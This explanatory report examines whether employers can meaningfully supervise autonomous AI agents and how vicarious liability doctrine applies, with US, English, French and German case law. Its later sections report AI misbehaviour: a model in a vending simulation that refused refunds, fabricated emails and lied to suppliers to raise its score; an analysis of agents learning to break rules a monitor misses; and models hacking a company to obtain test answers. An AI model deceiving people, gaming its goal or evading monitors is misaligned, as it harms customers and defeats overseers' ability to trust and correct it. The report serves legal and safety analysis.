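# Can employers meaningfully supervise fully autonomous AI systems?

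## What do "supervision" and "fully autonomous" mean here?

Employer liability law makes a business answer for harm its workers do to other people. Part of the usual justification is that the employer chose the worker, gave the instructions and could have stepped in. Businesses now give some of the same work to AI agents, which use an AI model to plan steps and carry them out through software such as email and payment systems. Some of these agents act without anyone approving what they do. If the employer could not have supervised such an agent, a familiar reason for making the employer pay seems to no longer apply, even though the injured person still has a loss.

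In this report, "employer" means a business that uses an AI system for work its staff would otherwise do. Laws on AI usually call this business the deployer. The developer, usually a different company, trained the AI model or built the product the employer uses. The report covers harm to outsiders. It does not cover disputes over employers' use of AI to manage their own staff, for instance to sort job applications or set shifts. *Employer’s Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (Gredka-Ligarska, 2025) has roughly the same scope. It deals with autonomous systems that do what only a human workforce could do before, and with injured people who have no legal relationship with the employer.

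### The three parts of supervision

A manager supervises a clerk who collects unpaid invoices by instructing her beforehand, watching her work, and correcting or stopping her when something goes wrong. He instructs her by giving her a list of overdue accounts, some template letters and a rule that she can't threaten anyone with court action until he has looked at the file. He watches by reading some of her letters, overhearing her calls and checking the complaints inbox. If he sees a demand addressed to the wrong person, he corrects her by telling her to withdraw it and apologise. If it keeps happening, he stops her by taking her off the job.

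In ordinary speech we tend not to separate instructing, watching and correcting, because a competent manager does all three, but they require different things. Instructing requires the manager to foresee what might go wrong. Watching requires access to the work and enough understanding to recognise a mistake in it. Correcting requires a way to step in and enough time to do so before the letter is posted. A manager who writes an excellent manual and then goes on holiday has instructed the clerk, but isn't watching or correcting the clerk's work. So we learn very little from hearing that a firm "supervised" its AI system unless we know which of the three it did.

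Instructions have gaps even when the worker is human. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that it would be impractical to foresee every scenario and include it in a task description. A clerk fills many of these gaps from a general sense of what her employer would not want. For example, she may know without a rule which information is too sensitive to pass on. Gabison and Xian warn that an AI agent may not be able to tell without clear instructions.

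### How an AI agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent keeps working. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. In its example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap and the agent doesn't know the cap, it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before it tries again. The agent works out this step from the goal and the obstacle rather than following a script.

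According to Anthropic, four components produce this behaviour: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in, including the files and systems it can reach. Different companies often supply these components. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, 13 of which were platforms for automating business tasks. It reports that the platform and the business that sets it up jointly produce the working agent. The platform's provider cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect what the underlying model does.

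There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Anthropic's definition matters more for supervision because it concerns the manner and means of the work rather than its result. In the older legal sense, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another. Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI systems can enter into such an agreement, and this report does not use "AI agent" in that sense.

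Suppose a firm gives its collections work to an AI agent. It connects the agent to its accounts, customer records and email, and tells it only to reduce unpaid invoices. The agent sorts the debts by age and sends polite reminders, which few people answer. It tries firmer wording on some debtors, and when money comes in faster, it uses that wording generally. It searches for new addresses for debtors who have moved. It sends anyone who still does not reply a demand that threatens court proceedings and a report to the credit agencies. One of these demands reaches a woman who has never dealt with the firm but shares a name with a customer who moved. She is distressed and pays a solicitor to reply.

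Nobody at the firm told the agent to threaten anyone or to treat a matching name as sufficient proof, but nobody told it not to. The case is invented, but the job is ordinary for software. SAP, the business software company, for example, offers an agent that emails customers to collect payment on unpaid invoices.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much of this the firm could have prevented depends partly on how much freedom it gave the agent. Engineers have graded such freedom for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Four levels are enough for the invoice case.

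| Step | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests whom to chase and drafts a letter | Decides, edits and sends |
| Approval of each action | Prepares every letter and waits | Approves or rejects each one |
| Approval of some actions | Sends ordinary reminders, but asks before it threatens court action | Decides on the threats only |
| Action without approval | Chooses and sends everything | Can read the records afterwards, and can perhaps stop the agent |

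The question concerns the bottom row. Once it has a goal, a fully autonomous system chooses and carries out its actions without a person approving each one. An agent in the third row is autonomous for the reminders but not for the threats.

Other scales divide the range of autonomy differently. The scale in the Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) also has four levels, but at its lowest the human already directs and approves every step the agent takes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its top level is stricter than the bottom row of the table, because the observer can read activity logs but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

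If "fully autonomous" meant only a system that accepts no input, the definition would partly answer the question, because nobody can correct such a system. The wider meaning also covers an agent whose employer wrote detailed rules beforehand, reads the logs every evening and can pause it at any time. Whether those measures amount to supervision is an empirical question. IMDA notes that instructions alone can make a large difference to how much an agent decides. An agent that must follow a detailed operating procedure has few decisions left to make, while one told to use its own judgment designs the whole workflow.

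Autonomy is also separate from ability, and Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. A very capable agent can be told to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. This matters for liability because when an agent acts without approval, somebody has usually allowed it to. The developer may have done so through the product's design, or the employer through a setting. In Anthropic's own applications, the user can mark each type of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. On HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues studied, approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

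Such arrangements are already in commercial use. Staufer and colleagues list six products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, whose agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and then run without human involvement. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which gives firms a motive to use such agents.

Most agent activity may still be tamer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions that its models took through customers' software. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures deserve some caution because they cover one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, almost half the actions were software engineering, and the company used Claude to classify them. They are also less comforting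 for the woman with the letter than they look, since the company's own example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a debt-collection agent does all day.

The same study shows that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible for programmers, who are often at the screen, but an agent that starts automatically when a database changes overnight may have nobody to interrupt it.

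### Who might have to pay

Three kinds of liability come up often in this subject. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm the defendant caused, however careful they were. Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for a wrong its worker commits in the course of the work, even if the employer was not at fault. An employer can also be negligent itself if it fails to take reasonable care in overseeing a worker, which lawyers call negligent supervision.

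If the clerk had sent the letter carelessly, and assuming the law recognises the woman's loss, she could sue the clerk for negligence and the firm for vicarious liability. If the manager had seen two earlier letters like it and done nothing, she could add a claim for negligent supervision. If the agent sent the letter instead, she would lose much of this recourse. The agent is not a legal person, so she cannot sue it. It also has no money, and on the usual view it cannot commit a wrong for which the firm might be vicariously liable. Gredka-Ligarska observes in *The use of autonomous AI in the labour process* that the law of damages has so far divided the world into humans and things, and that AI that replaces employees fits neither category well.

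That leaves the firm's own conduct, but it is hard to say what the firm should have done. It gave the agent a lawful goal. It could have added rules, but a useful rule would have had to anticipate a step that nobody at the firm had thought of. Nobody watched the agent, because the firm bought it to save the hours that watching takes, and the records might not have explained its choices anyway. Nobody stopped it, because the firm first heard of the letter from the woman's solicitor. The firm chose the goal but neither chose nor understood the steps. One can conclude that it did nothing wrong, or just as well that it was wrong to set an unwatched system on members of the public. Blaming the developer is no easier, because it trained the model without knowing anything about this firm's debtors. Herbosch (2025) describes the general problem in *Liability for AI Agents*: AI produces outcomes that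 neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate, some of those outcomes will do harm, and the law has to decide whether either should be liable.

An English court considered a simpler case in 2009. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but the company kept sending her bills and threats for eight months, even though she wrote and telephoned repeatedly and staff told her that the matter was settled. According to Out-Law News' *Debt collection can be harassment*, the company argued, among other things, that she should not have taken computer-generated letters as seriously as letters from an individual. Lord Justice Jacob answered that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". He added that British Gas's system had, at the very least, allowed the conduct to happen. According to the barristers' summary in 5RB's *Ferguson v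 British Gas Trading Ltd*, the Court of Appeal decided only that her harassment claim could go ahead. The company then settled.

Ferguson's case was easier than the invoice case in two respects. First, she had complained for months, so British Gas had every chance to correct its system, whereas the woman in the invoice example suffers her loss from the first letter. Second, an ordinary billing program follows rules that somebody wrote, so the judge could point to the people behind it. People set up the collections agent too, but none of them wrote a rule that produced the threat, so that part of the judge's answer is somewhat weaker here. His other point, that the company's own system allowed the harm, applies equally to the agent, whether or not anyone could have supervised it.

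## Does an employer's liability depend on supervision at all?

An employer's liability for human workers mostly does not depend on supervision. In the United States, England and France, an employer who chooses a worker well, instructs him clearly and watches him closely may still have to pay when the worker carelessly hurts a stranger. In Germany, proof of proper supervision can defeat the claim. Supervision also matters in all four countries because it helps courts decide who counts as an employee, and because failing to supervise can itself be a wrong by the employer.

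### What supervision does in the law

US courts often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that is not binding until a court adopts it. Under § 7.07, an employer is vicariously liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The section defines an employee as someone whose principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work.

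Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* illustrates the difference between an employee and an independent contractor with two people working in a store. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and directs the clerk's work. The electrician who comes to fix the lighting sets his own hours and fees, brings his own tools and works as he sees fit. The owner is liable if the clerk carelessly drops a box on a customer, but generally not if the electrician drops his ladder on her.

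The words "or has the right" mean that a store owner who never supervises his clerk is still an employer, because he could tell the clerk how to stack the shelves. Nobody has to prove that the owner used this legal power, or that using it would have prevented an accident.

Control also helps define the scope of employment. Under § 7.07, employees are within it when they do assigned work or otherwise act subject to the employer's control. They leave it when they pursue an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, the Arizona Supreme Court applied this test to an employee who drove negligently while working away from home, and held that the employer was not liable. According to the case note *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*, the decision made control the primary test in Arizona.

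The quality of supervision does decide a claim of negligent supervision. Under § 7.05 of the same Restatement, a business that acts through other people is liable for harm it causes by negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling them. The injured person usually has to show that the worker was unfit for the job and that the employer knew or should have known this before the accident.

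Unlike vicarious liability, a negligent supervision claim can cover things a worker did outside the scope of employment, such as an assault by a security guard whose record the employer never checked. For acts within the scope of employment, the claim is often redundant. Most US courts that have considered the point dismiss it once the employer admits vicarious liability, because it cannot increase the compensation.

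Supervision plays a different role in German law, where it can help an employer avoid liability. Under § 831 of the Civil Code, a person who appoints someone to a task must pay for damage that the worker unlawfully does to a third party while carrying it out. This liability does not apply if the employer took proper care in selecting the worker and, where the job called for it, in providing equipment and directing the work, or if the damage would have happened despite such care. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that German employers are liable only for their own fault, but that § 831 presumes a breach of duty, which the employer must then disprove. She describes the duty as selecting, instructing and supervising each person carefully. She uses "supervise" more narrowly than this report does, to mean roughly watching and correcting.

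The German Federal Court of Justice requires people to take only those precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". An employer who cannot follow a specialist's work might therefore be safer from liability than one who can, because there is less it could have done. But an employer may be careless if it gives a dangerous job to somebody it cannot supervise. Its fault would then lie in the decision to use that worker, not in anything it failed to do afterwards.

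Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes employers liable for damage that their employees cause in the functions they are employed for. The article's wording lets parents and craftsmen escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented what their child or apprentice did. Employers have no such defence. Mayrhofer accordingly calls the French rules stricter, and notes that whether the employer broke a duty of care is a less pressing question there. A French employer's main defence is that the employee acted outside his functions, without authorisation and for purposes unrelated to his job. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, settled in 1988 that the employer must prove all three.

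### One accident in three countries

A broken foot is a simpler test case than the debt-collection letter, because legal systems disagree about compensation for distress and legal fees. Suppose a removal firm sends an experienced porter to empty a flat. He is trained, the foreman checks on him regularly, and he has never had an accident. On the outside steps he reaches for his phone and loses his grip on a wardrobe, which lands on a neighbour's foot and breaks it.

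To hold the firm liable in the United States, the neighbour only has to show that the porter was careless and was doing his job at the time. The firm's training records don't affect its liability, because § 7.07 contains no defence for employers who supervised well.

In France the firm also pays, and the neighbour may have nobody else to sue. Since a 2000 Court of Cassation decision, employees who stay within the limits of their task are generally not liable to the victim.

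In Germany, an employer's liability for harm caused by an employee depends partly on supervision. A neighbour harmed by a firm's porter can sue the porter, but he may have little money. If she sues the firm, the law presumes that it chose or supervised him badly. The firm avoids liability under this rule if its records convince the court otherwise. German courts have made this difficult to prove in practice, and they also impose separate duties to organise a business properly.

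If the wardrobe had landed on the customer who hired the firm, § 278 of the Civil Code would have made the firm liable for the porter's fault as if it were its own, and good supervision would have been no defence. The neighbour has no contract with the firm, and neither did the woman who received the letter.

Now suppose the foreman had already seen the porter drop two loads while looking at his phone, and had said nothing. The German firm would probably lose its defence. The American firm would face an extra claim for negligent supervision, though the neighbour would probably not get more compensation. In France, the foreman's silence would not affect whether the firm has to pay.

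If instead the porter had been careful and a step that looked sound had crumbled under him, the American claim against his employer would fail, because he would have done nothing wrong. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, but it still requires a wrong by the worker. A French court might still hold the firm liable, since article 1242 also makes people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, in this case the wardrobe.

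### Workers whom nobody could direct

The older English test for whether a worker was a servant came from *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), in which Lord Justice Bramwell described a servant as a person subject to his master's command about how to do the work. Courts found this test harder to apply to workers who knew far more about the job than their employers. Taken literally, it meant that a sufficiently skilled worker was nobody's servant, so nobody was vicariously liable for him.

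The Court of Appeal came close to that position in *Hillyer v Governors of St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909). A patient woke from an examination under anaesthetic with injuries to both arms. The court rejected his claim against the hospital because the surgeon was not its servant, and the nurses, who normally were, took their orders from the surgeon once they were in the operating theatre. Lord Justice Kennedy thought that the hospital had undertaken only to choose competent staff with reasonable care and to supply proper equipment. On that view, a hospital that hired carefully was not liable however badly its doctors worked, which is close to the German defence.

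Ships' captains had always fitted the control test badly. Shipowners were liable for their captains' negligence, even though an owner in port could not tell a captain how to bring a ship through a storm. In *Stevens v. Seacoast Company* (1969), the captain alone hired the crew and controlled the vessel once it was under way. A US appeals court gave this no weight and remarked that nobody had explained how an owner could navigate from shore.

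The law on English hospitals' liability began to change with *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942). A radiographer employed by the council injured a patient by failing to shield her properly during treatment. The main question was whether an employer could be vicariously liable for skilled work it could not reasonably be expected to supervise. The Court of Appeal held the council liable. Lord Greene, the senior judge, reasoned that the hospital itself owed the patient reasonable care in her treatment and could not pass that obligation to someone else. He held that the extent of the obligation depended on the circumstances, and he treated visiting consultants differently.

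In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to doctors. A patient had an operation on two stiff fingers and was left with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. He couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had been careless. The court still held the hospital liable, because the hospital was responsible for all the staff who had treated him and had not shown how the injury could have happened without negligence.

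Lord Justice Denning rejected the argument that employers are not liable for professional staff because such staff do not take orders from lay managers. He pointed out that a ship's captain could say the same, and so could the crane driver in a 1947 House of Lords case, who had testified that he took no orders from anybody. Their employers were still liable. In Denning's view, employers are liable because they chose the staff for the task and can dismiss them, even though they often lack the knowledge to control how the work is done.

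Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer at the London School of Economics, discussed *Cassidy* in the *Modern Law Review* the same year. He argued that the control test belonged to an earlier society, in which masters generally knew the work better than their servants did. He called it "unrealistic and almost grotesque" to say that an employer controls how a ship's captain, a pilot or an engine driver works. Many workers were now hired for knowledge their employers lacked, so a test that assumed the employer knew more left out some of the workers most able to do harm.

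The Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) showed the limits of the new approach. Two men had minor operations at the same hospital on the same day in 1947, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had looked for cracks and found none.

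The trial judge had held that the hospital was not liable for Graham's acts. Graham was a visiting anaesthetist with his own private practice, and the hospital paid him only through a share in a fund for its medical staff. Lord Justice Somervell disagreed and would have treated Graham and his senior colleague as part of the permanent staff, although they were "qualified skilled men controlling as such their own methods". Denning went further and thought a hospital was liable for everyone it provided to give the treatment, whether permanent or temporary, resident or visiting. He excepted only doctors whom the patient himself had selected and employed.

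Nevertheless, the two men lost, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know about invisible cracks. The first English book to draw attention to them appeared in 1951. Dyeing the phenol a deep colour would probably have revealed the leak, but Graham had never heard of that precaution. Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". The hospital's inability to direct Graham was no defence, but it was not liable because none of its staff had been negligent.

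American courts had a similar argument about doctors. Relias Media's *Vicarious Liability and Independently Contracted Emergency Physicians* describes an early ruling that doctors could not be a hospital's servants because their skill and training put them beyond the control of lay boards. Courts followed this rule for years. In *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), New York's highest court pointed out that employers were already liable for other highly skilled professionals and saw no valid reason to treat doctors differently.

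### What replaced actual control

Courts still require some employer control, but less than they once did. According to the commentary on § 7.07, an employer's right of control may be weak, for instance over ships' captains and skilled professionals, but every employer retains some. In *Dias v. Brigham Medical Associates* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a patient who sues a doctor's employer does not have to prove that the employer had a right to control the particular treatment, as long as the doctor was an employee acting within the scope of the job.

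If the defendant is not clearly the employer, however, control over the treatment can become the main issue. In an earlier Massachusetts case, published on Justia, the city of Quincy hired and paid an emergency doctor, but a company called Quorum ran the hospital under a contract. The critical question for the jury was whether Quorum had the right to control or direct how he treated the patient.

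A right to control can also exist when nobody can exercise it at the crucial moment. The UK Supreme Court considered this in a 2024 tax case about part-time football referees. The organisation that engaged them could not practically step in during a match to change a decision, but it could instruct them beforehand and penalise them afterwards. The court found that its code of conduct, match-day procedures, assessments and merit table gave it a sufficient framework of control. The case concerned tax rather than liability for injuries, so it is only indirect authority here.

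English judges had been moving this way for some time. Alexi's *The test of control in the employment of professionals* quotes *Whittaker v Minister of Pensions* (1967), a national insurance case about a trapeze artist. Mr Justice Mocatta observed that surgeons and civil engineers could be employees even though their employers exercised "extremely little, if any, control" over how they used their skill. Greater control still made employment more likely. The UK tax authority takes a similar view in *ESM0517*, its guidance on employment status. Control remains important, but since the 1960s it has not been enough by itself to decide whether someone is an employee.

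Courts also began to ask whether the worker was part of the business. Denning proposed this test in *Stevenson Jordan and Harrison v Macdonald and Evans* (1952). He said that an employee's work is an integral part of the business, while a contractor's is only accessory to it. A ship's master is therefore an employee, but a pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship into harbour is not. Both know more about navigation than the owner, so skill cannot explain the difference.

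The word "integral" makes this test vague. A cleaning contractor could seem integral to an office if she has come every night for ten years and it could not open without her. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement of Employment Law*, approved in 2015, has a more concrete version. A worker is an employee if the employer controls the manner and means of the work or otherwise effectively prevents the worker from operating as an independent business. Signs of independence include deciding whether to hire assistants, what equipment to buy and when to serve other customers.

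Liability can also depend on the risk that the employer's activity creates. In the UK Supreme Court's *Various Claimants v The Catholic Child Welfare Society and Others* (2012), about 170 men sought compensation for abuse at a residential school. Some of the alleged abusers were teaching brothers from a Catholic institute. Other bodies managed the school and employed the brothers, but the court held that the institute shared the vicarious liability. According to the court's press summary, placing the brothers in a residential school greatly increased the risk of abuse by any who were inclined to it.

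Lord Phillips gave five reasons why it is usually fair to make employers pay, which Law & Religion UK's *The Christian Brothers, child abuse and vicarious liability* (2016) reproduces. The employer has greater means and is probably insured, the worker was acting on its behalf, the activity was probably part of its business, and it created the risk by giving the worker that activity to carry on. The last reason is that the worker was under the employer's control "to a greater or lesser degree". Lord Phillips added that many employees have skills that nobody else in the company could direct. He said the important point today is that the employer can direct what an employee does, not how he does it.

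This differs considerably from the "manner and means" of the American test, although the two would probably give the same result for most surgeons. Neither is especially principled. Lord Pearce acknowledged in 1964 that vicarious liability had grown from "social convenience and rough justice", in a judgment quoted by Fairclough (2012) in *Case Preview*. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, looks for a firmer basis in the idea that people who choose to act through others should bear the consequences of that choice. If she is right, the employer's ability to supervise matters only indirectly, because the employer made that choice either way.

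### Hiring someone for a result

It is still unclear why the store owner is usually not liable for the electrician's negligence, since the owner chose him, benefits from his work and could send him away. *Vicarious Liability and Independent Contractors* quotes Lord Bridge, who called this English rule on independent contractors "trite law", meaning that it is well established.

The electrician runs his own business. This explains the store owner's lack of liability better than the traditional explanation, which is control. The electrician sets his price, buys his tools, takes other customers and can insure against his own accidents, so the risk of a falling ladder belongs more to his business than to the store's. Under the traditional explanation, the owner bought working lights and left the method to the electrician, so the owner had no right to tell him where to put his ladder. That explanation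 is incomplete, because a hospital can be liable for a surgeon's negligence even though its manager cannot tell the surgeon where to cut.

The UK Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). The bank had sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations, arranging the appointments and supplying the form he filled in. Many of the applicants later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account and the bank was one of his clients. It added that when someone is clearly in business on their own account, there is no need to go through Lord Phillips's five reasons.

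Someone who hires a contractor can still be liable for choosing carelessly. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Alonzo v. Menholt*, a farm hired another farm to haul its sugar beet. One of the drivers, who had a suspended licence and convictions for drunk driving, was involved in a crash. The injured man sued the farm that had arranged the haulage, and the district court agreed that Minnesota recognises a claim for negligently selecting a contractor. Like a claim under § 7.05, this claim is for the hirer's own fault, so it does not make the hirer liable for everything the contractor does wrong.

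Some duties also stay with the hirer no matter who does the work. Lord Greene and Denning thought a hospital's duty to its patients was one of these. Many US courts reach a similar result by asking whether the patient would have thought the doctor worked for the hospital. In principle, the patient has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that she relied on this. *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart* reports that courts often hold hospitals liable without proof of either, and cites decisions from four states in 2022 and 2023.

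The label in a contract does not necessarily determine whether a worker is an employee. Relias Media's *Hospital May Be Held Liable for 'Independent Contractor' Surgeon's Alleged Mistakes* describes a hospital that argued its surgeon was an independent contractor because he used his own medical judgment. The court noted that the contract repeatedly called him an employee and that the hospital had enough control over his general duties despite his professional autonomy.

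### How far the surgeon is a precedent

Under the skilled-worker cases in the United States, England and France, an employer cannot escape vicarious liability for an employee by showing that it did not understand the work or could not have directed it. But the employees in those cases were people, and a surgeon differs from an AI agent in several ways. Some of these differences affect the employer's liability, while others mostly affect how well the employer can supervise.

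A surgeon's ability to explain her decisions helps the hospital watch and correct her work, but vicarious liability doesn't depend on that ability. In *Cassidy* the patient could not identify who had been careless, and the court expected the hospital to explain what had happened. In *Roe* the hospital called leading specialists to explain the injury, and won. An employer that cannot explain what its worker did may therefore be more likely to lose, at least when careful work usually prevents that kind of harm.

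The profession can also strike a surgeon off its register, which mostly helps with supervision. The hospital can check the register to see whom it can safely hire, and a surgeon who may lose her career has a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. The power of dismissal, which Denning emphasised, also works partly by giving workers a reason to be careful. A firm can switch off an AI agent, but that prospect may not make the agent more careful. Denning's other reason, that the employer chose the worker for the task, applies to the agent with little adjustment.

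An employer can be liable for a surgeon's negligence even if the patient cannot sue the surgeon personally. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was hurt through the negligence of her husband, who worked for the same employer. English law did not then allow spouses to sue each other for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal held that she could still sue the employer. French law goes further, because salaried doctors at private clinics who stay within the limits of their job are not liable to the patient, and the clinic pays instead.

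Whether an employer can sue the worker can affect who bears the loss in the end. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father and then recovered the money from the son in the company's name. An employer has no such claim against an AI agent, though it may have one against the supplier.

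Vicarious liability normally requires that the worker did something wrong. The husband in *Broom* had been negligent, even though his wife could not sue him. The usual view that an AI agent cannot commit a wrong is therefore a greater obstacle to vicarious liability than the agent's lack of money or legal personality.

Surgeons share professional norms that help with supervision, because another surgeon can watch an operation or read the notes and recognise a mistake. Courts also use these norms to judge whether the worker was negligent, which helps to decide liability. In *Roe* the judges asked what a competent anaesthetist would have known in 1947, and the answer decided the case. A debt-collection agent does work that people also do, so a court could perhaps compare it with a careful clerk. The comparison is harder when the agent works in a way that no clerk would, for example by testing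 different threats on thousands of debtors at once.

German law complicates this division because an employer there can escape liability by proving that it took care, so anything that affects its ability to supervise may also affect its liability. A surgeon's registration helps the hospital prove it selected her carefully, and her notes help it prove it checked her work. § 831 refers to damage that the worker causes unlawfully and does not expressly require the worker to be at fault, so German law depends less on finding a wrongdoer and more on what the employer did. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes extending vicarious liability to machines, which would require some way to judge whether a machine had acted wrongly.

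## What can an employer know about how the system pursues its goal?

Most claims based on a firm's own fault depend partly on what the firm could have known about its AI agent. In a negligence claim, a court asks which risks a reasonable firm would have foreseen. A claim for negligent supervision usually depends on whether the firm ignored warnings.

A firm can usually find out what its agent did, provided it kept good records. It has much weaker evidence of why the agent did it. It may predict the agent's next actions fairly well in ordinary cases but poorly in unusual ones.

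### From the instruction to the act

The firm in the invoice example told its agent to reduce unpaid invoices. That instruction leaves out how harsh the letters may be, how sure the agent should be that it has the right person, and whether it matters if a stranger gets upset. Most managers would think these points too obvious to write down.

The model inside the agent works from more than this one sentence. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of tools and whatever the agent has read so far, such as account records and debtors' replies. The model produces the next step from all this text. It may set itself a subgoal, such as finding a current address for a debtor who has moved, and pick a tool for it, such as a web search. The harness then adds the search results to the text, and the model uses them to produce the following step. By the time the agent sends a threat, it may have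 taken dozens of steps, and the firm's instruction is a small part of the text.

At each step, the model converts the text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers fixed during training to calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the fragments form a command to send an email, the harness sends the email. An engineer could search an ordinary billing program for the rule that treats a matching name as sufficient proof, but the model contains no such line, and a printout of every number in the calculation would not show a readable reason. Researchers can interpret some of these numbers, but a business that bought a debt-collection product cannot do so for one letter.

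The firm has a log of the agent's actions. A good log might show that the agent searched for a name at 2:14 a.m., opened a page with an address in another town at 2:15 and sent the demand there at 2:16. This establishes the order of events, but not whether the agent treated the match as certain, treated it as doubtful but worth a try, or never compared the two people.

### Meeting the stated goal

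An agent can also follow its instruction exactly and still do something the employer would never have wanted. If it is told to reduce the number of unpaid invoices, it can get debtors to pay, but it can also cancel the invoices or frighten people into paying money they don't owe.

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, found a commercial version of this problem in Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the test in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). Argon ran a simulated vending-machine business and was scored on its final bank balance. It came third, behind two OpenAI models. It refused refunds for faulty goods, fabricated confirmation emails and gave suppliers false information. In a passage of its reasoning that Andon Labs published, Argon concluded that it should ignore a customer's demand for a refund because paying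 would reduce the balance and so the score.

No real customer lost money, and Argon might behave differently in a real shop. But its goal was to make money, a very ordinary business instruction. The owner of a real shop would have seen a healthy balance at first, and legal claims some weeks later.

Training may explain part of this. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. To use invented figures, suppose completing the task earns 10 points, the penalty is 20 points, and the monitor catches one violation in five. If an agent can finish only by breaking the rule, it earns 10 − (0.2 × 20) = 6 points on average by breaking it and nothing by obeying it, so training strengthens the rule-breaking.

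A penalty of 60 points would reverse the result, making the average 10 − 12 = −2. But Baum notes that further training can also make an agent better at evading the monitor. If the monitor now catches only one violation in ten, the average rises to 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent again gains points on average by breaking the rule. The argument is theoretical, so it explains how such behaviour could arise but not how common it is. It does fit a case described in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

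### What it did, why it did it and what it will do next

An employer can know what an agent did without knowing why, and can know both without being able to predict what it will do next. An employer can also predict an agent's behavior without understanding it. For example, a firm might learn from experience that one in a thousand of its agent's demands reaches the wrong person, but not know why.

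Instructing depends mostly on prediction, since a manager writes rules against the mistakes he expects.

To watch an agent, a manager has to know what it did, soon enough to act on it, and have some idea of what it should have done. The manager doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning to see that a demand went to the wrong woman. But understanding it would help him with mistakes that look like successes. If the agent picks between two people with the same name more or less at random, about half of its letters will reach the right person, and those letters will look fine.

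A manager who wants to correct the agent can stop it if he knows what it is doing, but repairing it is easier if he also knows why. If the agent accepts any matching name as proof of identity, requiring a matching date of birth as well should solve the problem. That rule wouldn't help if the agent relied on an out-of-date record of the right person. A firm that can't find the cause can still try a change and count the errors afterwards. It can also take away the agent's ability to send threats, which prevents them whatever the cause.

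The injured person's lawyer needs the reason less than one might expect, because a negligence claim against the firm is about the firm's own conduct. The lawyer needs the log to prove that the firm's agent sent the letter, and also needs evidence that the firm should have expected something like it.

### The PocketOS deletion

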